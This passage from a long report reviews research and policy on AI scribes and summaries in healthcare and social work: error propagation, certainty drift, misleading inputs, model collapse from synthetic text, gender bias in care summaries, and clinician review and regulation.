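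For each admission, the researchers chose a diagnosis that appeared to be absent from the record. A model reworded one passage of an existing note to make the control version, then added the diagnosis to the reworded passage as an open possibility to make the edited version. Some of the added diagnoses were related, meaning they often occur alongside the patient's main illness, and others were unrelated. The reader model wrote a hospital course from each version.

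The propagation rate is the share of admissions in which the added diagnosis appears in the hospital course from the edited record but not in the one from the control record. In symbols:

π = (1/n) × Σ mᵢ(edited) × [1 − mᵢ(control)]

Here n is the number of admissions, and Σ means adding up the results for all of them. For admission i, m is 1 if the hospital course mentions the diagnosis, as either possible or confirmed, and 0 if it doesn't. Here is how the formula treats 50 invented admissions:

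| Edited record's hospital course | Control record's hospital course | Admissions | Value for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the diagnosis | Does not | 10 | 1 × (1 − 0) = 1 |
| Mentions the diagnosis | Mentions it too | 2 | 1 × (1 − 1) = 0 |
| Does not | Mentions the diagnosis | 1 | 0 × (1 − 1) = 0 |
| Does not | Does not | 37 | 0 × (1 − 0) = 0 |

The values add up to 10, so the propagation rate is 10/50, or 20%. The two admissions in the second row don't count, because the model mentioned the diagnosis even without the edit.

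In the real experiment, the main reader model carried forward 24.6% of the related diagnoses and 16.1% of the unrelated ones. The gap between those figures could be due to chance. Rates for five other models ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for related diagnoses and from 2.5% to 23.9% for unrelated ones.

Nearly all the diagnoses that reappeared were still described only as possibilities. At most 0.6% of admissions in any test, or one hospital course, showed hardening. Du and colleagues found far more of it in their handover summaries, even with an instruction to preserve doubt. Liu and colleagues gave their reader models a similar instruction, so the prompt can't explain the whole difference. The two studies used different models and counted different kinds of phrases.

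The reader model was instructed to rely on the notes, so it was roughly following its prompt when it carried a hedged diagnosis forward. It had little way to detect that the diagnosis didn't belong in them. The two models that wrote the most accurate hospital courses from the original records also carried forward the most added diagnoses, and the least accurate model carried forward the fewest. More capable models may therefore pass on more of these additions because they pick up more of what the notes contain.

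A model that leaves out added diagnoses may also leave out real concerns. In the invented hospital stay, the night doctor wrote "clot? scan if no better" in a single note. A reader model could treat that much like one of the added diagnoses, about three-quarters of which the main reader model left out. A real concern would often come with more supporting evidence, which might help keep it in the summary. But a hospital that tuned its summary tool to drop every possibility mentioned only once would also lose the night doctor's question.

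Standard quality scores barely changed with the added diagnoses. The researchers made 70 comparisons of similarity and rated quality across models and types of diagnosis, and only two showed a difference larger than chance would normally produce, which is about as many as would be expected if the edits had no effect. An extra phrase changes little in an otherwise identical summary, so a hospital that tracked only average quality would probably miss the addition.

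Longer additions seemed to spread more. When a different model wrote the edits, the main reader model carried forward only 10.2% of the related diagnoses and 8.3% of the unrelated ones. The second editing model typically added five or six words, compared with 16 for the first, and edits of similar length spread at similar rates. The groups were small, but if the pattern holds, a scribe that explains a weak idea at length would do more harm than one that mentions it briefly.

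### What the clinician's check changes

A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 pairs of hospital courses without knowing which came from the edited record. In 22 of them, he agreed with the LLM judge about whether the diagnosis had propagated, so the judge's counts seem reliable.

The clinician judged only 14 of the 24 additions to be overcalls and considered most of the others reasonable given the rest of the record. To check that each diagnosis was absent, the researchers had searched for its official billing title and a list of synonyms, which could miss a condition that doctors had recorded under another name. The 24.6% is therefore the rate at which added diagnoses reappeared, including some that were not errors.

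Seven of the 14 genuine overcalls had propagated. The researchers had chosen equal numbers of pairs with and without propagation, so this proportion doesn't show how often overcalls spread. The clinician thought five of the seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. That share is worrying, but it is based on one person's judgement of seven cases.

The experiment also differs from ordinary use. About 95% of the edits used the billing title word for word, which is not how clinicians usually write. No clinician reviewed the inserted text before the reader model received it, whereas a doctor who signs a draft might delete an unsupported diagnosis. The licence for the patient data led the team to run every model on its own computers, so it tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download. The researchers only added material, so they could not measure the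 effect of omissions such as the missing flight.

### Why a low rate doesn't show that an error fades

If every model read only the previous model's summary, errors would soon disappear at a propagation rate of 20%. Only a fifth would survive each step, so about one in 3,000 (0.2⁵) would remain after five steps.

But the original note stays in the record, and each later model can read it again. Liu and colleagues tested only one round, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. Suppose five models summarise the same record over a year, and each has an independent 20% chance of repeating the error. The chance that at least one repeats it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. That summary may then enter the record, which gives the next model two places to find the error.

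The true figure could be much lower. The same model will often make the same choice about the same note, so the five chances aren't fully independent. A test may also rule the diagnosis out, or a clinician may correct the note. Some readers depend on a chain of summaries, and a family doctor who receives only the discharge summary won't see an error that it left out.

Repeated rewriting can also change how certain a statement sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five LLMs paraphrase 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. In one report, the radiologist had listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible explanation for a finding, but the paraphrase gave it as the cause.

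Each model then paraphrased its own output, for up to five rounds in all. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the sentences more certain than the original after one round and 40% after five, so a single-round test would have missed half of the increase. The share of sentences that became less certain stayed roughly flat for all the models.

These chains exaggerate the problem in one respect, because no model had access to the original sentence, whereas a model working from a patient's record often would. The researchers also chose the sentences so that half expressed uncertainty, and the paraphrasing prompt did not ask the models to preserve it. When the models rewrote the full findings section of a report once, certainty changed in only 2% to 5% of the sentences that could be matched. Another LLM judged all of these changes, and people who rated a sample of the same material often disagreed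 with one another about which version sounded more certain.

### When the second model suggests a diagnosis

A model that reads a record to suggest a diagnosis could act as a check on the earlier clinician if its diagnosis is independent of theirs. Lopez, Everett and colleagues tested this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), using 61 difficult cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine. They used eight models in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much the model reasoned before answering.

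Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case description alone. In other runs, it also received a clinician's list and an instruction to analyse the case independently and not mimic the clinician. The expert version contained the correct diagnosis. For the misleading version, the researchers removed it and replaced the expert's next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might propose.

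On average, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often with the expert's reasoning and 5.4 points less often with the misleading reasoning. The two figures aren't a fair comparison, because a model could gain from the expert's reasoning simply by copying its list, which contained the correct diagnosis. The misleading list omitted that diagnosis but included no argument against it.

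That makes the misleading list much like a note with an omission, except that the models still had the full case description. They lost accuracy even though they could have found the right answer there. A model that relied on the invented patient's visit note would also lack the key facts, so it would be far less likely to recover.

Individual models varied widely around the average. GPT-4o included the correct diagnosis 29.8 percentage points less often after the misleading input, whereas Gemini 3 Pro barely changed. More reasoning helped in some families of models but not in others. The reasoning versions of GPT-5 rarely gave up a correct diagnosis when a clinician argued for a wrong one (5.6% to 7.3% of the time), but when they were wrong and the clinician argued for the right answer, they switched to it only about a quarter of the time.

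Models also repeated dangerous advice. Lopez and colleagues had clinicians rate how much harm each misleading next step could cause, and ran every case 20 times. On average, the models repeated 32.1% of the potentially fatal steps at least once and 5.3% in more than half of the runs. They might have proposed some of these steps even without the clinician's input. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, repeated many of the less harmful steps, but the clinician's input hardly increased its overlap with the list of harmful steps.

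One remedy was to add a statement that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning. GPT-5 without its reasoning mode included the correct diagnosis in 75.5% of runs on its own and 65.1% after the misleading input. The statement eliminated this drop without reducing the benefit of expert input. This is another reason to keep doubt in a note. If an AI scribe turns "probably heart failure, not sure" into "heart failure", it may remove the words that would make a later model examine the case more carefully. However, Lopez and colleagues did not test signed notes, and a brief hedge in a long record might have less effect than a statement directly before the clinician's reasoning.

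The source of a claim can matter too. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) added false statements to multiple-choice medical questions and tested 11 model configurations. Adding one statement in support of a wrong answer lowered average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. The models changed 51.5% of the answers they had originally got right, and 69.5% when the statement appeared to come from an authority such as a guideline or a discharge note.

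The models did much better when the added text also included a true statement supporting the correct answer. They abandoned only 18.7% of their correct answers, even though the text contained a false statement for every wrong option. This suggests that a slanted account in a patient's record does less damage if the record still includes the facts against it, as in the invented hospital stay when the summary mentions the flight.

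Exam questions are only a rough guide to patient records. Many of the false statements were invented medical rules, such as a wrong threshold for treatment, whereas a slanted note can contain only true statements about one patient. Reviewers who checked a sample agreed only 84.3% of the time that the original answer was still correct with the false statement added, so a few of the changed answers may have been defensible.

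### Reading AI text and training on it

In all of these experiments, the models read the text as input, and reading it did not change them. If a hospital corrects a misleading note, the next model to read the record gets the corrected version, and other patients' records are unaffected. Training, however, changes the model itself. A model trained on thousands of slanted notes could reproduce that slant in other patients' records, and correcting the notes afterwards would not undo this.

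He, Xiang and colleagues trained a model on real clinical text and used it to generate synthetic text (*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, January 2026). They then trained a fresh copy of the original model only on that synthetic text, and repeated the process for four generations. Because they started with a fresh copy each time, any decline came from the training text, not from repeatedly training one model.

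In a set of 790 mixed clinical documents, the number of different medical terms fell from 656 in the real text to 222 in the fourth generation's output. In the sample that the researchers examined, models trained on chest X-ray reports stopped mentioning masses, nodules and fractures but still mentioned common findings such as pneumonia. Rare findings are the easiest to lose because each generation has fewer examples of them to learn from than the last.

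Two physicians then edited 100 discharge summaries from successive generations until they were fit for use. They had to rewrite 56.8% of the text from the model trained on real summaries, and 87.6% by the third and fourth generations. Even that first model was poor, so a better one might decline more slowly. Much of the work used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, but specialist terms also disappeared when the researchers trained a newer, much larger model on eye-clinic notes.

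In a related test, models were trained on synthetic reports to describe real X-rays. The share of reports that gave false reassurance when an important abnormality was present rose from 13.3% to 40.3%, while the rate of invented findings stayed about the same, so the models' errors were mostly omissions. The results for individual conditions need more caution because He and colleagues report in one place that detection of collapsed lungs fell to 30% and in another that the models reported collapsed lungs in 95% of images.

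Mixing in real text helped a great deal. The researchers measured how badly each model predicted real clinical text using perplexity, a score where lower is better. Perplexity was 211.5 after four generations without any real text, 8.2 when a quarter of the training text was real, and 6.2 when three-quarters was. Using more synthetic text made the score worse.

The experiment was a deliberately accelerated, closed loop. Hospital records still contain a lot of human writing, and clinicians edit at least some AI drafts before signing them, so the extreme results don't predict what will happen to medical AI. But they suggest that developers need to know which notes people wrote, and He and colleagues recommend permanent labels on AI-generated text in patient records. The labels might also help a model that only reads patient records, since it could treat an AI summary as a restatement of earlier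 notes rather than a new opinion.

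## AI-drafted records in social work and other agencies

Social workers also use AI scribes, and social work records often affect a person's life more directly than a medical note does. A council uses a needs assessment to decide whether an older person gets help at home. A court may rely on a social worker's report when deciding whether a child can stay with their parents.

As in psychiatry, few tests could reveal that an account is wrong, since no scan shows whether an 84-year-old can cook safely or how frightened a child is at home. Much of the evidence is what the person and their family said, so a draft that distorts their account makes much of the evidence unreliable.

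Other agencies may then rely on that account. In *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a February 2026 webinar from CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care, Stephen Morgan described how staff at Dumfries and Galloway Council use an AI scribe called Magic Notes for initial referral discussions and child planning meetings. The council's partner agencies have agreed to this. Morgan also pointed out that adults come back to read their childhood files, which for some may be the fullest account of their early years.

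A person's story could go through several AI drafts. *Transcribing trust* (Parker, 2025) lists UK government tools for the justice system, hospital discharge summaries and council meetings.

### A court report that turned a danger into a strength

A case from the Australian state of Victoria shows that an AI draft can make a sign of harm look like good parenting. The case, described in the state information commissioner's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (OVIC, 2024), involved ChatGPT rather than an AI scribe. The worker was preparing a Children's Court report about a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences. Child protection staff had received a report that the father used the child's doll for sexual purposes. The court report presented the doll as a strength of the parents' care, because they had given the child "age-appropriate toys".

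The parents may really have given the child the doll. Someone who checked only that fact would find no error, even though the sentence presents evidence of danger as evidence of good parenting.

About a week after the worker submitted the report, a legal officer noticed signs of AI drafting while preparing for another hearing. OVIC concluded, on the balance of probabilities, that the worker had used ChatGPT and that the report's flaws had not changed any decision about the child. The department then reviewed a year of cases from the worker's wider unit and found signs of possible ChatGPT use in 100 of them. These signs don't prove that staff used ChatGPT or that the case documents contained errors. OVIC ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection staff until 5 November 2026.

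### What social workers say about AI scribes

In February 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of AI on society, published a study of AI scribes in social work. The researchers did 39 interviews across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. The interviews ran from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a legal advice organisation for adult social care. Most were with social workers who had used the tools, and the rest were with managers who bought or evaluated them and with outside experts. The researchers then sorted the answers by theme, according to Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026).

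Most of the social workers were enthusiastic. Oliver Bruff, a researcher on the study, told the CELCIS webinar that some had halved their time on documents, though others saved only two or three minutes here and there. Many felt more present in conversations because they no longer had to take notes. Some also thought the tools recorded things they might have forgotten, according to Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*.

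The same people described serious errors. One social worker's draft indicated that a client had suicidal thoughts, although the client had never mentioned any. The social worker noticed the error and removed it. If it had stayed in the file, the next worker might have treated the client as suicidal. It could also have been hard to correct later, because if the client denied having such thoughts, a worker might suspect the client was hiding them.

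In another case, the draft described things like the weather or someone's pets when the social worker wanted it to cover the parents' intense arguments, which were distressing the child. A teacher or court officer who skimmed such a record could easily miss the main reason for concern.

Social workers also complained about the drafts' language. Some found it "very academic and very formal", and one called the way her tool referred to children "horrific". Wording matters more in a social work record than it might in a list of test results, because the person's own words are often the evidence. In an invented example, a child says "I hide when Dad shouts" and the draft reads "the child reports exposure to parental conflict". The next reader doesn't learn that the child hides, and may not learn that the child is afraid. The experiments with trainee doctors described earlier suggest that wording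 can affect how a reader judges someone, but they did not involve social workers.

Some errors reached the official record. One social worker had seen wrong names on a child's file, along with talk about somebody's cat, after a colleague failed to proofread a draft properly. Bruff said that none of the interviewees thought errors had got through in their own work, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' records. The interviewees may have been unusually careful. Some of them had probably also missed errors of their own, since people can only report the mistakes they notice.

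The interviews show that these errors happen, but not how often. Thirty-nine interviews are too few to estimate a rate, and nobody compared the drafts with recordings. Interviewees may also remember alarming errors better than ordinary drafts. Councils can't easily fill the gap because their evaluations mostly measure time saved. In *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026), the institute's associate director accepts that responsible use of the tools might produce records as good as a stretched social worker's own notes, or better.

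### The same care notes about a man and a woman

At the London School of Economics, Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested whether models describe men and women differently by having them summarise the same notes with the person's gender swapped. A social worker who reads a single draft about a woman can't make that comparison.

The notes came from one London council and dated from 2010 to 2020. In each, a social worker described an older person's care needs in 200 to 500 words. Rickman removed notes that would not make sense after a gender swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. He also removed notes mentioning domestic violence. He used Llama 3, a model from Meta, to tidy the spelling and write the swapped versions. A program then checked that both versions had the same number of sentences and the same number of words in each,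 apart from gendered words. This left 617 pairs of notes.

Four models summarised every note at six length settings. Two were older models from 2019, Google's T5 and Meta's BART. The other two were small versions of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, both released in 2024. Together they produced 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. (The university's press statement, LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), gives 29,616 pairs, which is twice the number in the paper.)

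Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women on any measure. Gemma showed the most:

| Gemma's wording | Times used about women | Times used about men |
|---|---|---|
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |

Gemma used about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men. These gaps are modest, but some pairs differed sharply. In one, Gemma wrote that the man had treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" after a fall, while the woman had "subsequent health complications". Both descriptions are accurate, but a care worker who reads the second wouldn't know to watch for confusion, which might return.

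Omissions seem to explain such differences better than invented illnesses do. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases where a model added a term that was not in the original. Gemma opened many more of the women's summaries than the men's with phrases like "The text describes". In a short summary, such phrases could take up space that the men's summaries used for details of their health.

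Gemma also used "able" more often for men (848 times, against 689 for women), so not every difference made men sound more dependent. Its summaries of men seem to have been more direct about both abilities and limitations. The models' output also varies from run to run, so any single pair of summaries could differ by chance. The totals are better evidence than the examples, and a repeat with about 400 invented notes gave similar results.

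The study doesn't explain why Gemma and Llama 3 behaved so differently. Their training differed, but Rickman did not test which differences mattered. Llama 3 may also have had an advantage because it had tidied and swapped the notes, though Rickman did not test this either. Its good result doesn't show that it is unbiased in general. Rickman cites other research in which Llama 3 showed more gender bias on summaries based on Wikipedia.

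Both models are old by the standards of late 2026. Google said Gemma had already reached its third generation by the time the study appeared, according to Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care*. Nobody appears to have published the same test on newer models. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) and *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) also swap patients' gender, but they test AI triage advice rather than summaries of care notes. LSE says it is unclear which models councils use. The study is therefore good evidence that a summary tool can describe men and women with identical needs differently, and that buyers should test for this, but it does not show that any council's current tool has this problem.

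### How one word could change an assessment

No social worker used Rickman's summaries to make a decision, so any effect of a changed word on someone's care is an inference. English law shows how such an effect could occur.

Under *The Care and Support (Eligibility Criteria) Regulations 2015*, an adult's needs qualify if they come from an impairment or illness, leave the adult "unable" to achieve at least two of ten listed outcomes, and as a result have, or are likely to have, a significant impact on the adult's well-being. The outcomes include keeping clean, dressing appropriately and eating properly.

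"Unable" has a wider meaning here than in ordinary speech. It covers people who need assistance, and people who can do something alone only with significant pain, distress or anxiety, or with danger to themselves or others. It also covers people who take much longer than would normally be expected.

As an illustration, suppose the invented patient with heart failure has gone home, still breathless, and asks the council for help. She tells a social worker that she washes and dresses herself, but that this now takes over an hour because she has to keep sitting down. "I manage," she adds. Here are two ways an AI scribe might draft this part of the assessment:

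> Draft A: She is unable to wash and dress in a normal time. It takes her over an hour because she has to stop and rest.

> Draft B: Despite her breathlessness, she is independent with washing and dressing.

Draft A gives the council evidence on two outcomes, which is enough for her to qualify if the effect on her well-being is significant. Draft B suggests that she meets neither. But "independent" is a fair description in ordinary English, and a social worker who remembers her saying "I manage" could easily approve it.

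Six months later, a different social worker reviews her case, reads "independent" and asks whether anything has changed. She truthfully answers no, so the reviewer repeats the word in the new assessment. Two social workers now appear to agree that she needs no help with washing and dressing, although neither recorded that it takes her an hour.

A good assessor could prevent this by asking how long she takes, and a reviewer who visits might see her struggle. Rickman expects in-person assessments to reduce the effect of a biased summary but thinks it would be optimistic to expect them to remove it. A manager who approves funding from the paperwork alone would have no chance to see her or ask her questions.

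Softer wording won't always matter. In one of Rickman's pairs, a man with dementia was "unable to meet his needs at home", while the woman "requires assistance with daily living activities". A reader who knows the regulations should treat these alike, since needing assistance counts as being unable. In a more worrying pair, Gemma described an 84-year-old man as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, but described the matching woman as "independent and able to maintain her personal care" despite her limitations.

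### Two minutes or line by line

Social workers accept responsibility for checking AI drafts, but they disagree about what this involves. Some told the Ada Lovelace Institute that they spent about two minutes looking for glaring errors before pasting the text into the council's system. Others checked every line, which took so long that they saved no time. The institute's report, quoted in Rowley's *Scribe and Prejudice*, found that some social workers had seen misrepresentations that could lead directly to harm, while others were less aware of the risks.

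A social worker doing a two-minute check might catch a wrong name or an invented mention of suicide, but is much less likely to catch "independent", which requires remembering the hour and recognising its legal importance. Even a line-by-line check can't reveal the kind of gender bias Rickman measured, because the social worker never sees how the tool would have described a man. Parker similarly argues that persistent low-level bias may be harder to spot than plainly wrong content.

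Pressure to save money could shorten the checks further. One manager in the study wanted to find out whether AI would let social workers make two home visits a day instead of one. If a council fills all the time saved with extra visits, its staff will have less time to read the drafts.

Dumfries and Galloway Council requires staff to edit every note, and its managers check it again. Morgan said part of their job is to make sure that records are personal to the child or family and don't look as though AI wrote them. Personal records are better for families, but if staff only polish the style, they may also remove the clues that would help a later reader recognise an AI draft. Such clues alerted the legal officer in Victoria.

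Agencies also have different rules on AI tools. Some councils ban AI scribes from statutory work (work the law requires them to do), while others allow them. Some police forces ban the tools from meetings with social workers and children because the forces doubt the tools' accuracy. Health services have their own rules on approved products and clinical sign-off. A court could therefore receive an AI-drafted account from one agency and an account written by a person from another, without knowing which is which. Bruff called for records to make AI use easier for decision-makers to identify. He also said it was unclear who would be accountable if an AI error led to a wrong decision about someone's care.

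### What carers think is fair

Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, asked 1,127 carers in England, recruited through an online panel, how fair AI note-taking tools seemed. They excluded 25 carers who failed an attention check. About half cared for someone who had had a needs assessment.

Each carer read one of three versions of a story about Alex, who needs help because of mobility problems. In the first, the social worker typed notes during the meeting. In the second, an AI tool summarised the recording, and the social worker reviewed the summary and corrected it where necessary. In the third, the social worker used the AI summary without checking it against the recording. The carers then rated nine statements about the assessment, five of which appear here with their average scores out of 5:

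| Statement | Typed notes | Checked AI summary | Unchecked AI summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave enough information for a fair decision | 3.66 | 3.69 | 2.86 |
| Treated Alex as a person | 3.85 | 3.49 | 2.76 |
| Respected Alex's privacy | 3.96 | 3.38 | 3.01 |
| Gave Alex enough control | 3.36 | 3.14 | 2.37 |
| Was transparent | 3.63 | 3.65 | 2.78 |

The checked AI summary did about as well as typed notes on six of the nine statements. Carers rated it lower on privacy, on treating Alex as a person and on collecting only necessary information. The unchecked summary did much worse on almost every statement.

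Meers and colleagues don't claim that their sample is representative, and their survey measured how fair a process seemed, not how accurate its records were. The carers also knew exactly what had been checked. A real person in Alex's position would probably hear only that a social worker reviews the summary, which could take two minutes or two hours. The survey didn't test how carers would feel about a review that took only two minutes.

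The researchers also sorted the carers' written comments into four groups by attitude. Enthusiasts welcomed the tools, though even they wanted a person to stay involved. Cautious adopters wanted safeguards first. Pragmatists had doubts but thought stretched services made AI inevitable, and resistant carers objected to it in social care because they thought it would miss emotion and human contact. Meers told the CELCIS webinar that most of those who commented were cautious adopters.

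Many cautious adopters wanted the person being assessed to see the summary and correct it. This could catch errors that a social worker's check would miss. The invented patient knows that washing and dressing take her an hour, so she could object to the word "independent" if someone showed it to her and explained what the council would take it to mean. This would work less well for a young child or someone with advanced dementia, who may need another person to speak up for them. In a child protection case, parents might also dispute an accurate record because it counts against them.

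## What clinicians' review before signing requires and catches

Like social workers, doctors who use AI scribes can either skim the draft or read it closely and lose much of the time the scribe saved. Health services and regulators treat the doctor's review as the main safeguard against a bad draft.

### The duty to check every draft

NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the person who uses the scribe "responsible and accountable" for the accuracy of whatever enters the record. They must check the notes every time, "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review", and correct any inaccuracy before the text enters the record. If the scribe has translated a consultation, someone who understands the language may need to check it too. The instructions for clinicians don't specify how long a review should take or whether it should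 include the transcript.

The guidance also explains that accuracy in data protection law means personal information must be "correct, not misleading and kept up to date". The invented patient's note arguably fails this test, because it misleads the next reader by leaving out her long flight and painful calf. A clinician who took "not misleading" seriously would look for omissions as well as false statements. But the practical instructions mention only inaccuracies, so a busy doctor could easily think the task is just to find false statements.

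Once a professional has signed a summary as accurate and adequate, the organisation can delete the recording and transcript, unless it needs them to monitor the tool. If the signing doctor doesn't notice that the summary omits the flight, probably only the patient can bring it up later.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* also asks organisations to train staff, audit notes continually and make sure that users approve each output before anyone acts on it. A July 2026 letter from NHS England and the medical device regulator, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, adds that hospital boards should consider the risk of automation bias.

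The rules are less settled in the United States. The Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, has issued guidance on responsible use of AI with a coalition of industry and clinicians. But according to *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (2026), it remains unclear who should set the rules and validate the models. Some health systems have written their own instructions. UTHealth Houston's guide to AI scribes, *Introducing*, requires the clinician to review the entire note, remove anything fabricated and sign a statement that it "accurately reflects the encounter". The guide also lists rapid sign-off as an audit risk, because it can be detected in the record system's data. Those data could identify a doctor who signed a long note after five seconds, but not one who read it for five minutes without noticing that the flight had been left out.

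The doctor in the invented case could follow every one of these rules and still sign the note as it stands.

### Why the British regulator relies on review

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Great Britain. Under the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), an AI scribe is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. The MHRA gives worked examples, including these:

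| What the product does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Summarises a consultation for a clinician to review | No |
| Drafts a discharge summary from the record for a clinician to review | No |
| Sorts facts into problem and medication lists for a clinician to confirm | No |
| Summarises a consultation and offers suggested diagnoses | Yes |
| Only summarises, but its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning" | Yes |
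| Saves notes without review and orders tests by itself | Yes |

A clinician checks the output in all three examples that fall outside regulation. The MHRA reasons that a text can be useful in clinical decisions without having a medical purpose, and compares scribes to software that summarises a meeting between clinical experts. The comparison seems weaker for a note that goes to another service. People who attended a meeting can correct the summary, but the emergency doctor who reads the invented patient's note wasn't at the first appointment.

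The first and fifth products in the table could be identical software with different advertising. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects that similar tools may face different rules depending on how companies market them. It is also concerned that responsibility will fall on individual clinicians and hospital trusts. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates argue the ruling relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess.

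Suppliers of AI scribes to the NHS must follow a clinical safety standard for digital products even if their software is not a medical device. NHS England's guidance for organisations is not fully consistent with the MHRA's examples, since one passage still suggests that AI summarisation would probably make a product a medical device.

### Who answers for a signed error

Professional bodies hold the person who signs a note responsible for it. The AMA's *Using health AI in the exam room* says physicians remain legally and ethically responsible for what they sign, including any codes and diagnoses the AI suggested. The Health Professional Councils Authority, an Australian regulator, tells clinicians in New South Wales in *Why AI scribes still need human oversight* that "You, and only you, are responsible for your records".

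Who would pay compensation is less clear. NHS England calls liability for AI "largely uncharted", with few court cases to go by. An NHS trust cannot hand over its duty of care to patients to anyone else, so a claim may end up with the trust if no other party is clearly liable or the supplier lacks enough cover. NHS England advises trusts to reduce this risk through their contracts with suppliers.

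Holding signers responsible for a note gives them a good reason to read it carefully. It does less to stop an error that passes through several notes. If the emergency doctor repeats the first doctor's "heart failure exacerbation" in her own note, each is responsible for their own note, but neither has a duty to notice that her diagnosis came from his.

### What clinicians change in a draft

The most detailed account of what clinicians do with AI drafts comes from the University of California, Irvine. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared drafts with final versions for 200 notes by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties. The clinicians used two commercial scribes between September 2024 and August 2025. Software marked every inserted, deleted or replaced word, and eight coders then sorted the changes into 713 edits. One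 edit could belong to several categories, so these shares add up to more than 100%:

| What the edit changed | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medicines | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Social circumstances | 17.8% |
| Names and personal details | 8.8% |
| Switches between everyday and medical terms | 7.2% |
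| Abbreviations | 4.5% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |
| Politeness and rapport | 3.1% |

Most edits changed clinical content. These clinicians often clarified which test they had ordered, or whether it had been done yet. They also added missing doses, narrowed broad diagnoses, and removed symptoms that were not part of the patient's current problem. Cosmetic changes, such as shortening "right arm" to "R arm", were much less common.

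An edit doesn't prove that the scribe made a mistake, because a doctor may add something that nobody said aloud. The coders agreed only moderately (a score of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), so small differences between categories mean little. The biggest limitation is that Guo and colleagues sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so their study can't show how often clinicians sign a draft unchanged, or how many errors remain in the notes they edit.

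It also can't show which section of a note needs the most correction, because the sample included 149 histories and 135 assessment-and-plan sections but only 18 physical examinations and 12 sets of results. These numbers partly depend on which sections clinicians chose to draft with AI. In the Dutch study *Ambient scribe in general practice* (van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues, 2026), almost all of the 12 participating GPs said the scribe summarised the physical examination incorrectly, so they had to type that section themselves. A microphone can't pick up what a doctor sees or feels unless the doctor describes it.

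### Why they make these changes

In a companion study, *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the same health system in January and February 2026 about why they edited the drafts. Most had used the scribe in more than 50 visits. Twenty-six mentioned making notes more professional or quicker to read, 25 mentioned specialist detail and completeness, and 25 mentioned billing, legal protection or the strength of the evidence. Only 17 mentioned protecting the record from errors. These counts show how many clinicians raised each reason, not how often each one led to an edit.

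Some of the errors they described would seriously mislead the next reader about the patient. One draft attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient. Another included a discussion of chemotherapy for a different patient, because a nurse had come into the room to ask about it. Drafts could also "latch on" to a side issue and list it as a separate diagnosis, or keep an early version of the patient's story after the patient had clarified it.

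One clinician's diagnosis appeared in a draft "as if the patient said it". The diagnosis may be right, but the next doctor would give it less weight if it read as the patient's belief. The census by Fox and colleagues found the opposite error, in which a patient's report was presented as a clinician's finding.

Clinicians also restored negative findings. A patient's statement that she has no chest pain can help rule out a heart problem, but some clinicians found that drafts left out such answers to questions they had asked. Without the answer, the next doctor can't tell whether the patient said no or nobody asked.

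Clinicians made other edits for readers outside the clinic. A neurosurgeon made sure that notes listed the weeks of physiotherapy a patient had already tried, because an insurer might otherwise refuse to approve the operation. Such details may be true and useful, but a note written to get an insurer's approval may also give more space to the case for surgery than to doubts about it.

### Doubt that clinicians put back

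Many of the interviewed clinicians had seen their drafts turn tentative statements into definite ones. One complained, "I say 'possibly this'… and the AI writes it as if it's definitive". Another had learned that the draft would give a diagnosis as confirmed unless the clinician said aloud that a test was meant to confirm it. Clinicians responded by adding words such as "likely" or removing unconfirmed problems from the assessment.

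Seventeen of the 30 participants described edits that changed the degree of certainty, but only 29 of the 713 edits (4.1%) in the other study were of this kind. The interviewers had shown participants examples of such edits, which would have brought them to mind, and a clinician who made one only once a week might still mention it. The 4.1% may also be too low, because some edits to diagnoses clarified whether a condition was established or still under investigation. The low share could mean that the drafts seldom overstated certainty, or that the clinicians seldom noticed when the drafts did.

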